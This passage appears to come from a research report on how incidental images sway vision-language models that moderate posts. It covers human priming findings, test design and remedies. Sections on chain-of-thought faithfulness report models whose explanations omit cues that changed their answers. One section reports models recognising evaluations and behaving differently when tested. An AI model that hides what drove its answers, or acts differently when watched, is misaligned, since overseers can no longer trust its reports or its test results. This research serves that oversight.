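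Hughes, Cummins and Hussey (2023) asked people after each judgement whether the picture had influenced it, and found much larger effects on the trials where people said it had. Awareness of the influence might produce most of the effect, or people might infer that a picture influenced them because it matches the answer they gave. Kurdi, Melnikoff and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Automaticity Features of the Affect Misattribution Procedure*, found evidence for the second explanation in seven experiments with 2,350 participants. The same association appeared when people judged whether a picture had influenced somebody else, and when the picture came too late to have affected the response.

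A model's explanation raises the same doubt. If an operator asks a VLM whether a rifle influenced its verdict of "violates", the model could output "yes" simply because rifles and violations seem related. To find out, the tester has to replace the rifle and check whether the verdict changes.

### Photographs that make claims seem true

Photographs can also affect whether people believe a claim. In *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed people the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the person at work. One group judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and another judged "This famous person is dead". When the name was unfamiliar, the photograph made people more likely to judge either claim true.

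The photographs could not have been evidence for both claims, and the result rules out a simple tendency to think that people in photographs are alive. A further experiment found the same effect with general-knowledge claims, such as that giraffes are the only mammals that cannot jump. Short verbal descriptions of the celebrities had a similar effect to photographs, so the cause is not specific to pictures.

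If moderators respond in the same way, a related photograph could make them more likely to agree with either claim, that a post breaks a rule or that it is acceptable. LLaVA's shift toward "true" when given irrelevant text looks similar, but the model shifted toward "no" when the permitted answers were "yes" and "no". A moderation study would need to vary both the claim and the answer words before comparing the two effects.

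The human effect also depends on what else people see during the experiment. Newman and colleagues reported in 2015 that related photographs made claims seem truer when each person saw some claims with photographs and some without, but not when each person saw all the claims with photographs or all of them without. They suggest that a photograph matters when it makes a claim easier to process than people have come to expect.

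A VLM that judges each post in a separate conversation has no other posts to compare it with, so this explanation can't account for a presence effect in such a test. A closer parallel would be to put many posts in one conversation and attach photographs to only some of them.

The same issue complicates the comparison between people and models in the word-rating study. Each participant saw both white squares and photographs, while the models rated every word separately. If seeing both made people respond more to the photographs, the difference between people and models could be even larger if people also rated each word separately.

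### Which priming results replicate

Some famous claims about priming have not held up well. In *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) asked 30 students to unscramble sentences. For half of them, the sentences included words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo". These students then took an average of 8.28 seconds to walk down a corridor, compared with 7.30 seconds for the others. The researchers reported a similar difference in a second group of students.

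Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no effect. In a second experiment with 50 people, they led half of the experimenters to expect slower walking after the old-age words and the other half to expect faster walking. People who had read the words walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. This suggests that cues from the experimenter were necessary for the effect, though the words may also have contributed.

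Two other failed replications are more relevant to incidental images. Earlier studies had reported that photographs containing an American flag made people's political views more conservative, and that a faint picture of money behind the instructions made people more supportive of the existing social system. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested both claims, along with 11 other effects, in 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, but these two did not.

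Semantic priming has much stronger support. *The Semantic Priming Project* (Hutchison, Balota and colleagues, 2013) collected responses to 1,661 target words from 768 people. On average, related primes reliably made people milliseconds faster at recognising a word or reading it aloud. This gives little reason to expect a word or picture to change someone's politics or walking speed.

The failed replications of social priming studies aren't evidence against the VLM experiments, which other researchers can check by running the models again. But researchers can't cite the original studies as evidence that a subtle picture would influence a moderation verdict. A VLM test has no experimenter to give unintended cues, though a tester can still favour an expected result by choosing prompts or pictures after seeing the model's responses.

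### Exposure, attention and memory in a VLM

A model can draw on image tokens throughout its answer, so they have no exposure time and don't fade as a glimpse of a picture does. A tester can reduce a picture's contrast or cover it with noise, but this limits the information in the picture rather than the time available to process it.

A tester could still check whether a picture that the model can't identify affects its verdict. The tester would reduce the contrast until the model can't tell a rifle from an umbrella, then see whether the two pictures still lead to different verdicts. A difference would mean that the model had used information it couldn't report. It would not show whether the influence was fast and automatic or slow and deliberate, so it would be only weak evidence that the model processes primes as people do.

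In a model, the closest equivalent to the delay between prime and target is the order of the input. Each token draws only on earlier ones, so a picture can change how the model represents the post's words only if it comes before them. A picture that comes after the post can affect only what follows. Comparing the two orders could help a tester find out whether a picture disrupts the reading of the post or affects the decision afterwards. But models have usually been trained more on one order than the other, which could also account for some of the difference in verdicts.

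The word "attention" also means different things in psychology and in VLMs. In psychology, it is a limited ability to select some information and ignore the rest, as when the people in Tipper's experiment named the red drawing and ignored the green one. In a VLM, it is only a weighting of tokens. The weights are a rough guide to influence, and a large weight on the picture doesn't mean that the model could report having noticed it. A map of these weights therefore can't replace an awareness check or an experiment that changes the picture, and it doesn't support the claim that a model was "distracted" in the way a person is.

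A tester can also reset a model and give it the same post with every picture. People would remember the post or guess the purpose of the test, which is why Omar and colleagues had no human change rate. With two separate groups of people, researchers can calculate only a range for how many verdicts a picture changes. If a share $p_1$ of one group removes a post with a lake, and a share $p_2$ of a comparable group removes it with a rifle, the share of people whose verdict depends on the picture is between

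$$|p_1 - p_2| \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p_1 + p_2,\; 2 - p_1 - p_2)$$

If 40% of people remove the post with the lake and 52% remove it with the rifle, the picture could have changed the decisions of anywhere from 12% to 92% of people. A fair comparison with a model should use the difference in removal rates for both, which is 12 points for people here, because the model's change rate has no exact human equivalent. Running one model 1,000 times is also not equivalent to testing 1,000 participants, because it measures that model precisely but gives little evidence about models in general.

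### Whether the reasoning mentions the image

A tester can examine one practical aspect of a VLM's awareness without settling whether the model is conscious. When an image changes the model's answer, the tester can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the image. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought and describe it as faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the answer.

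Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked models questions about pictures and added cues that suggested a wrong answer, either as marks in the image or as written hints. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly reported that an eight-sided shape was purple, but answered "red" when marks in the image suggested that option. Its reasoning did not mention the marks.

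The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without a cue. These are the results for misleading marks alone, on drawings of coloured shapes and on photographs with recoloured objects:

| Model | Shapes: followed the marks | Shapes: mentioned them when following | Photographs: followed the marks | Photographs: mentioned them when following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44 of 50 | 4 of 44 | 19 of 68 | 0 of 19 |
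| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 48 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 45 | None followed |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31 of 33 | 27 of 31 | 12 of 41 | 0 of 12 |
| Gemma3-4B | 15 of 18 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 26 | 1 of 8 |

The models followed the marks on the photographs 39 times in total, and only one explanation mentioned the marks. InternVL3.5's explanations usually mentioned the marks on the shapes but never did so when it followed the marks on the photographs, so how often a model's explanations mention the marks on one task may not predict how often they do on another.

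Mentioning a cue didn't mean that a model resisted it. When the researchers added a written hint that endorsed the same wrong answer as the marks, Qwen2.5-VL's errors on the shapes rose from 44 to 49 out of 50. Errors whose explanations mentioned no cue fell from 40 to 6. If $f$ is the share of answers that follow a cue and $a$ is the share of those answers whose explanations mention one, then

$$\text{silent errors} = f(1-a)$$

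With both cues, the silent error rate is 0.98 × (1 − 43/49) = 0.12. The model followed cues more often, but it also mentioned them more often, so silent errors became less common. A tester who measured only silent errors would have concluded that the model had improved.

Of the model's explanations for its 49 errors, 35 mentioned only the written hint, three only the marks in the image, five both and six neither. The researchers did not separately ask the model to identify the marks, so when an explanation omitted them, we can't tell whether the model failed to detect them or detected them but didn't report them.

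Some results look more like noticing a cue and failing to correct for it. With both cues present, InternVL3.5 chose the wrong answer for all 33 shapes and mentioned at least one cue every time. In another test, a warning that the written hint might be wrong cut Qwen2.5-VL's silent errors from 39 to 5 out of 49, but the model still followed the hint 43 times, as often as without the warning. Warnings also did not reduce the affect misattribution effect in people. However, the researchers counted any reference to a cue as a mention, so a mention does not establish that a model had identified the cue's influence on its answer.

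They also tested newer commercial models with both cues. GPT-6 Luna chose the endorsed wrong answer on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, and none of its explanations mentioned a cue. It never followed the cues on 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 shapes and mentioned a cue every time. These samples are small, and the questions about style and similarity had only two options, so any wrong answer counted as following the cue.

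Each of these cues pointed to a particular answer, as the emojis in the sentiment experiment did, and the questions were about the pictures. The study is therefore good evidence that a model's explanation can leave out a part of the image that influenced its answer, but it can't show how often a moderation model would do this.

### When an omission is not evidence of unfaithfulness

Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, tested ordinary picture content instead of hints. They used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each picture, then measured how far the probabilities of the answers shifted. When there are two possible answers, this shift is the change in the probability of either one. They also checked whether the model mentioned the object when explaining its answer for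 either picture.

Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it shifts the model's output more. Across eight VLMs, the correlation between the two was only 0.200 on general questions about pictures and 0.129 on judging whether a statement fits a picture. When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the correlations rose to 0.303 and 0.264, but even the higher one accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

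Explanations written after the answer did better. One possible reason is that a chain of thought adds variation, because a small change in the picture can change the reasoning and then the answer. The control experiment fits this. When the editor redrew a picture without removing anything, the average shift for Qwen3.5-9B was 0.079 if it reasoned first and 0.035 if it answered first.

When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its answer changed without any mention of the removed object in 8.1% of the picture-and-statement pairs. Redrawing the picture with nothing removed changed 8.0% of the answers in a sample of 500 of these pairs. When the model answered first, the figures were 4.0% and 3.6%. Many of the unexplained changes could therefore have come from the editing rather than from the missing object, in which case the explanation may have been right not to mention the object.

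The instructions in a moderation test can make it even harder to interpret an explanation that omits the picture. If the prompt tells the model to disregard the picture, a good explanation will often not mention it. The omission is then evidence of a problem only if the picture changed the verdict. Even in that case, the model may have followed the instruction when writing its explanation but not when reaching its verdict.

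*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reach the right answer through steps that misdescribe the image. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to training that rewards a model for including visual information in its reasoning but doesn't check whether that information is correct. A moderation model could therefore learn to mention a picture whether or not the picture affects its verdict.

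The written reasoning may also contribute less to an answer than it appears to. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL the reasoning it had produced without misleading cues, then tested it on the same 50 photographs with the cues present. It answered 30 correctly with the full reasoning, 38 with only its earlier answer, and one with the reasoning but not the answer. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the answer that the reasoning contained. However, the edited reasoning consisted mostly of general strategies, so the result doesn't mean that detailed reasoning is useless.

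### Whether models recognise that they are being tested

People who guess the purpose of an experiment may change their behaviour to help or impress the experimenter. Models can sometimes recognise tests too. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use, then asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0.83 means the model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time.

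That study used direct questions, so it measured whether the models could recognise a test, not whether they would do so unprompted or act differently as a result. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Anthropic, 2025) offers some evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising tests, the model behaved worse in some evaluations.

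Neither result concerns incidental images or moderation verdicts. But if a VLM applies a rule more carefully when it recognises a test, the measured effect of a picture could be smaller than its effect in real posts. Recognising a test could also create a false presence effect. A post with a plain grey rectangle looks more artificial than one with no picture, so the model might respond to signs of a test instead of the presence of an image. A tester can reduce this risk by using bland photographs that people might post.

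A model that behaves differently during tests may have learned that test questions tend to have particular kinds of answers, and isn't necessarily like a person trying to please an experimenter. If the model writes "this may be a test" in its explanation, that is useful evidence that it has recognised one. The lack of such a remark is only weak evidence that it hasn't, for the same reasons that an explanation can leave out an influential image.

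### Should researchers call it priming?

The best argument for using the word "priming" for both people and models is that it describes a relationship between stimuli and responses without specifying a cause. Psychologists already use it for effects with different causes, such as the fast associations and slow expectations in Neely's experiment. The term also connects VLM research to useful methods, including matched targets, neutral comparisons and checks of what the participant detected. In the word-rating study, photographs shifted the ratings of people and models in the same direction.

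The argument against using the word is that it encourages readers to assume more similarity between models and people than the experiments have found. Yoshida and colleagues did not test people, and a shift toward the answer an emoji displays is weak evidence that models and people share a mechanism.

The comparison between people and models would be more convincing if the effects also weakened or disappeared under the same conditions in both. The evidence for this is mixed at best. In Jiang and colleagues' study, people seemed to discount photographs that didn't fit the word, while the models did so only partly.

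"Priming" seems a reasonable term for the experimental design and for the measured influence of a picture. "Human-like priming" is a stronger claim that requires people and models to judge the same items under comparable conditions. For moderation, researchers could give both groups the same borderline posts with related and unrelated photographs, and vary whether every post or only some posts have a photograph. If this variation changed how people responded to the photographs but not how a model did, similar average effects would probably have different causes.

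## Testing a moderation system and reducing the effect

A platform can test its own moderation system directly by attaching different incidental images to the same posts and comparing the verdicts. Published research lacks this test. The hard parts are choosing posts and images that give a fair result, and separating the effect of the images from ordinary instability in the verdicts.

### Setting up the test

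The tester first fixes everything except the image, including the model version, the operator's prompt, the order of text and picture, the threshold and how refusals are handled. Changing the prompt can reverse the image's effect. In the idiom experiment by Omar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled literal sentences on a scale from 0 to 3. When the prompt included worked examples, replacing the aligned picture with the misleading one moved the average label 0.32 points toward the pictured meaning. When the prompt asked for reasoning instead, the average moved 0.36 points the other way. A result from a simplified prompt may therefore not apply to the deployed system.

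Next, the tester scores a large pool of posts without images and draws equal numbers from each part of the score range, including posts that break the rule and posts that don't. A test of only clear cases would probably find very little. In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave seven open VLMs questions whose answers were in a written passage and added an irrelevant picture. On easy questions, the picture changed at most 0.5% of the answers that had been correct without it. On school exam questions, it changed between 0.7% and 8.8%, depending on the model.

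People then have to confirm that the images are incidental. At least three reviewers, with the written rule in front of them, should apply the swap test to each pair of post and picture. They need to see the two together because the photograph of the neighbour looks harmless until it appears beside the insult. The tester should set aside any pair on which the reviewers disagree. Automatically selected images need this check too. When Zhou and colleagues used software to find captions for questions about pictures, a model acting as judge rejected 9.6% of the retrieved captions because they gave away or contradicted an answer.

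Each remaining post runs under six conditions:

| Condition | Example | Compare with | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | The text alone | A second identical run | Ordinary instability |
| Blank image | Grey, white and black rectangles | No image | A presence effect |
| Noise | Random pixels | Blank image | Sensitivity to visual detail without meaning |
| Unrelated photograph | A mountain lake | Blank image | Sensitivity to real photographs |
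| Suggests a violation | A rifle on a wall | An umbrella on the same wall | A content effect, perhaps toward "violates" |
| Suggests harmlessness | Two people hugging in a park | The same people standing apart | A content effect, perhaps toward "allowed" |

All the pictures should have the same dimensions so that they add the same number of tokens, because a longer input can itself lower accuracy. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked three open VLMs questions about one picture and added up to five irrelevant pictures. Five real pictures lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, while five black rectangles of the same size lowered it by 3.2. The longer input therefore explained only about a quarter of the loss.

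The tester should also run each post at least twice in every condition, with the same settings as the live system. The share of labels that differ between identical runs is the background change rate. For each run, the tester records the label, the margin, the combined probability of the permitted answers, and any refusal.

Finally, the test needs a separate set of images that should affect the verdict, including some that break the rule only in combination with the text, to detect a system that ignores images.

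### Change rate and net shift

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 posts through the system twice, once with an umbrella in the image and once with a rifle. With the rifle, 90 posts move from "allowed" to "violates" and 60 move from "violates" to "allowed". The change rate is 150 posts, or 15%. The net shift is 30 posts, or 3 percentage points, toward "violates".

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, indicates whether such an imbalance could easily be chance. It uses only the posts that changed. If $b$ posts moved one way and $c$ moved the other, the statistic is

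$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(90-60)^2}{150} = 6.0$$

If the rifle did not tend to shift verdicts in either direction, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time and a value of 6.0 or more about 1.4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the rifle makes the system stricter, provided the posts are independent.

Now suppose that 75 posts move each way. The change rate is still 15%, but the net shift and the statistic are both zero. The platform's overall removal figures would not reveal the problem, even though 150 posts would get different verdicts with the two pictures and one verdict in each pair would be wrong. The labels in the idiom experiment followed a similar pattern.

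A McNemar statistic of zero therefore does not mean that the images had no effect. The tester also has to compare the 15% with the share of posts whose verdicts change between identical runs. If that share is 3%, the images clearly affect the verdicts. If it is 14%, most of the changes probably come from instability, and the platform would gain more from making the system consistent than from reducing the effect of images.

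### Posts that share an image

McNemar's test treats each post as a separate piece of evidence, but if all 1,000 posts came with the same rifle photograph, the result might be due to its dark background or a sign in one corner rather than the rifle. Adding posts would make the estimate of that photograph's effect more precise but would provide no evidence about other rifles.

The same problem arises in a milder form when groups of posts share pictures. If $g$ posts share each picture, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the changes of two posts with the same picture, the test overstates the evidence by a factor of roughly

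$$D = 1 + (g-1)\rho$$

Even a small correlation between changed verdicts on the same picture matters. Its size can be roughly estimated from Ong's prisoner's dilemma experiment in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*. The spread of Pixtral's choices across the pictures of kindness implies a correlation of about 0.06 between two choices made with the same picture. It could be higher or lower for changed verdicts.

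If the 1,000 invented posts used 20 pairs of rifle and umbrella pictures, with 50 posts per pair, a correlation of 0.06 would give a $D$ of 3.94. Dividing the statistic of 6.0 by this factor gives about 1.5, which is below 3.84, so the apparent evidence of a net shift disappears. With 200 pairs and five posts per pair, $D$ would be only 1.24 and the corrected statistic would be 4.8, which still exceeds 3.84. Collecting more pictures is therefore better than reusing a few pictures on more posts.

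Resampling is more flexible than this correction. The tester draws pictures at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the posts for each drawn picture and recalculates the net shift. Repeating this several thousand times gives a range of plausible values. Omar and colleagues resampled their 200 sentences this way because each sentence had produced many labels. If each post also appears with several pictures, the tester should resample the posts as well.

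### From a small shift to thousands of posts

A shift that looks negligible in a test can affect many people on a large platform. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 990,000 are harmless, and that incidental images raise its false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.3%. It would then wrongly flag 12,870 harmless posts instead of 9,900, an increase of 2,970. If the system catches 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful posts in both cases, the share of flagged posts that break a rule falls from 45% to 38%. Human reviewers would spend more of their time on harmless posts.

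The tester can't multiply the raw test result by the number of posts, because the test contains far more borderline posts than the platform does. Suppose 98% of the platform's harmless posts are clear cases, with a net shift of 0.1 points, and 2% are borderline, with a net shift of 10 points. A test with equal numbers of each would give an average of about 5 points. The figure for the platform is

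$$0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 0.298$$

or about 0.3 points, as in the example above.

Detecting such a shift directly in ordinary posts also takes a large sample. If the images cause the system to flag 5 more harmless posts in every 1,000 and stop flagging 2 others, the tester needs about 6,100 independent harmless posts for an 80% chance of a significant result. Sampling by score and then weighting the results requires fewer posts, but the tester must know how the platform's posts are distributed across the score range.

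### Telling the model to ignore the image

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In the game with kind and aggressive pictures, Ong tested adding the words "Ignoring the image" and, separately, asking for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how many more defections per 200 choices the model made on average with aggressive pictures than with kind ones. A negative number means the model defected more with the kind pictures.

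| Model | No remedy | Told to ignore the image | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 0.6 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.3 | 6.1 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3 | 2.5 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.5 | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 19.0 | 15.4 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 0.6 | −2.3 | −5.4 |

The instruction significantly reduced the gap only for GPT-4o, whose gap was already small. The gap also shrank for the other four models that had responded to the pictures, but the results varied too much between pictures to rule out chance.

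Even when the gap between kind and aggressive pictures shrinks, a model may still behave differently than it would without a picture. Pixtral defected 74 times in 200 without one. When told to ignore the image, it still defected an average of 127 times with kind pictures and 143 with aggressive ones, so most of the change from the text-only result remained. For Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction raised defections by about 15 with both kinds of picture. In moderation, a similar change would make the system stricter or more lenient for every post with an image.

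Jiang and colleagues tried five instructions in their word-rating experiment with Qwen2.5-VL. The next table shows how much each one reduced the average error when the model rated words beside ImageNet photographs. Negative numbers mean the error grew.

| Instruction, in short | Hard-to-picture words | Easy-to-picture words | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image may be irrelevant, so rate only the word | +0.37 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.24 |
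| Ignore unrelated visual details | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.26 |
| Use the image only if it helps | 0.00 | −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.13 |
| Do not let irrelevant content influence the rating | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.04 | −0.15 |
| If image and word seem mismatched, prioritise the word | +0.39 | +0.05 | +0.35 | −0.38 |

Only two of the five wordings of the instruction reduced the error on abstract words, and all five increased it on concrete words. This is probably because the photographs had made Qwen2.5-VL's ratings worse for abstract words but better for concrete ones, and an instruction that weakens the photographs' influence would undo both changes.

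A moderation system would face a similar trade-off between incidental and probative images. An operator would probably prefer to tell the model to use the image only if it helps, because the model could then still consider the neighbour's photograph. But that wording had almost no benefit in the word-rating experiment. Instructions can also have side effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more borderline questions after Zhang and colleagues told it to disregard a blank image.

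### Step-by-step reasoning

In the game, reasoning reduced the effect more than the instruction did. Qwen2.5-VL's gap fell from 16.5 to 4.4 defections per 200 choices, and Pixtral's fell from 19.0 to 1.4. Individual pictures within each group also made less difference. The standard deviation among Pixtral's kind pictures fell from 24.8 to 7.1, close to the 5.6 that chance alone would produce.

However, the prompt asked the models to use "Theory of Mind" and plan ahead as well as to think step by step, so some of the benefit may have come from directing them to the opponent's likely choices. It also made both models defect more often overall. Averaged over both kinds of picture, defections rose from 68 to 117 out of 200 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 136 to 162 out of 200 for Pixtral. Adding reasoning to a moderation prompt might similarly reduce the effect of images but cause the platform to remove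 far more posts, and the platform would then have to reset its threshold.

Reasoning doesn't help reliably on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues measured how often an irrelevant caption changed a correct answer to a question about a picture. The average across seven models was 7.6% with the ordinary prompt and 12.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Some of that rise could be instability that the written reasoning added, and the experiment used irrelevant text instead of irrelevant images. The result is still a good reason to test reasoning on the moderation system before paying for it on every post.

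Reasoning takes time and computing power, and a platform that handles millions of posts a day may not be able to use it for all of them. It could use reasoning only on borderline posts, where images are most likely to change the verdict. However, the written reasoning won't reliably show an image's influence. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that only a quarter of the models' reasoning traces mentioned visual distractors.

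### Masking image tokens

Software with access to a model's internals can mask some of the image tokens so that the model can't use them. The hard part is choosing which ones to mask. Ong tested two ways of choosing on Pixtral, using the payoff tables in which red and green cells affected the model's decisions. He masked between 50% and 90% of the image tokens, starting with either those that received the least attention or those least similar to the written instructions.

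Neither method removed the colours' influence while keeping the payoffs readable. The effect weakened steadily once the software had masked more than 70% of the tokens, but it stayed statistically significant until 90%. By 80%, Pixtral's reasoning already showed that it could no longer read the table. The experiment covered one model and one pair of pictures, so a better way of choosing tokens might succeed. The results suggest that low attention and low similarity are poor signs that a token is irrelevant.

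Huynh and colleagues had more success because they already knew which pictures were irrelevant. They studied 2,323 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly with the relevant picture alone but got wrong when five others were added. In nine of the model's 28 layers, they stopped the text tokens from using information from the added pictures. This corrected 47% of the errors and made wrong only 5% of the answers that had stayed correct with the added pictures.

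Blocking only the direct path from the added pictures to the final token, where the model produces its answer, corrected just 3%. Most of the influence seems to have passed through the words of the question first. If the same is true in moderation, an incidental picture changes how the model represents the post, so correcting only the last step would come too late.

This technique has little practical use for a platform, because software that could identify a picture as incidental could delete it. If the software misclassified the neighbour's photograph as incidental and masked it, the post would look like an ordinary complaint.

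### Judging the text and the image separately

Another approach is to have the model check the text and the picture separately, so that the verdict on the text can't depend on the picture. But neither check can catch a violation that exists only when the two are combined. The platform therefore also needs a joint check, where the picture can again influence the verdict.

How much separate judging helps depends on how the platform combines the results. If it removes a post whenever any of the three checks finds a violation, an incidental picture can no longer get an abusive text approved, because the text check catches the abuse. But the picture can still get a harmless post removed through the joint check.

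The experiments by Huynh and colleagues support a stricter version, in which the model determines whether a picture is relevant before giving its verdict. Five irrelevant pictures lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 13.1 percentage points, and naming the relevant picture in the prompt recovered only 2.3 points. When the model had picked the right picture and the researchers removed the rest, its accuracy recovered fully. A moderation system would likewise do better to remove a picture it classifies as irrelevant than to keep it and note that it is irrelevant.

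The model in that experiment only had to find the picture a question was about. With one irrelevant picture present, Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly between 89.5% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the question set. Deciding whether a photograph changes the meaning of an insult is probably harder.

A platform could instead make the decision from the margins. It would run the post with its own picture $v$ and again with a bland photograph $v_0$, and calculate

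$$\Delta = m(t, v) - m(t, v_0)$$

If $\Delta$ is no larger than the shifts that incidental images usually cause, the platform keeps the verdict on the text alone. Otherwise it uses the joint verdict. Suppose nearly all incidental images in the test shifted the margin by less than 1.0. A picture of a lake that raises the margin from −0.2 to +0.1 would have no effect on the verdict. The neighbour's photograph, which raises it from −0.2 to +1.6, would lead to removal. But if another probative picture raised the margin only from −0.5 to +0.3, the platform would ignore it and leave the violation up.

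This works only if probative images usually shift the margin more than incidental ones do, and they may not. Palaskar and colleagues found that models often mislabel pairs that are unsafe only in combination. If a model barely responds to such combinations, no cut-off will separate probative images from incidental ones. The tester can check this by comparing the shifts from the probative set with those from the incidental images. Separate judging also takes several model runs per post instead of one.

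### Adjusting scores and retraining

If incidental images mostly shift margins in one direction, the operator can calibrate the scores by subtracting the average shift. If images add 0.3 to the margin on average, for example, subtracting 0.3 from the margin of every post with an image has the same effect as raising the threshold for those posts from 0.50 to about 0.57. This kind of correction restored most of LLaVA's original answers in the experiments with irrelevant text.

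The operator has to estimate the push using only incidental images. Posts with images might break the rules more often than posts without them, so an average over all posts would include some of the images' real value as evidence. The adjustment also doesn't help when 75 posts move each way, because there is no average push to subtract. It can also make the system miss weak violations, since a combination that breaks the rule with a margin of +0.2 would drop to −0.1 and stay up.

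Contrastive decoding runs the model with and without the image and adjusts each answer's probabilities according to the difference. Zhou and colleagues used it to strengthen the image's influence against irrelevant captions, which reduced the share of changed answers from 7.6% to 5.3% on one set of questions but made no difference on another. To protect a verdict on text, the method would have to weaken the image's influence instead, which would also weaken the influence of images that are relevant evidence.

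Retraining has the strongest results so far. Huynh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on questions with varying numbers of irrelevant pictures and penalised it when its answers depended on them. For a question with $N$ irrelevant pictures, their training loss is in essence

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_N)$$

$L_{\text{answer}}$ penalises wrong answers. The second term measures how far the answer probabilities with the irrelevant pictures, $p_N$, differ from those without them, $p_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

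With five irrelevant pictures, the original model answered 51.4% of questions correctly under a measure that required the right answer in every order of the options. Ordinary training on the same questions raised this to 64.1%, and the extra penalty raised it to 67.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from including irrelevant pictures in the training data. Accuracy with only the relevant picture also rose, from 70.7% to 74.8%.

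Zhou and colleagues trained a small addition to each model's weights so that irrelevant captions would affect its answers less. The addition reduced the share of changed answers from 7.6% to 3.7% and lowered scores on general tests by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. However, one model lost 10.3 points when the researchers tripled the addition's strength.

These results don't show whether retraining would make a moderation model miss more violations. Every question in the first study had one relevant picture, and every question in the second had its answer in either the picture or the text. Neither study included cases where a model has to combine a harmless text with a harmless picture to reach the right answer. A model could therefore learn to ignore any picture that seems unrelated to the text without scoring worse on these tests. A training set that pairs the same text with several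 harmless pictures should also pair it with pictures that change the label.

### The cost in missed violations

Suppose 1,500 of the invented platform's 10,000 harmful posts break a rule only through the combination of text and image, and the system currently catches 600 of them. If the platform moderated posts by their text alone, it would avoid the 2,970 extra false flags but miss those 600 violations. This would be worthwhile only if a missed violation were less than about five times as bad as a wrongly flagged post.

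A more selective remedy might remove 95% of the extra false flags but lose 10% of the violations that the system now catches through combinations. It would avoid about 2,820 false flags and miss 60 more violations, so it would be worthwhile if a missed violation were less than 47 times as bad as a false flag. A platform might accept that trade for rudeness but reject it for threats, where one missed post could lead to someone being hurt.
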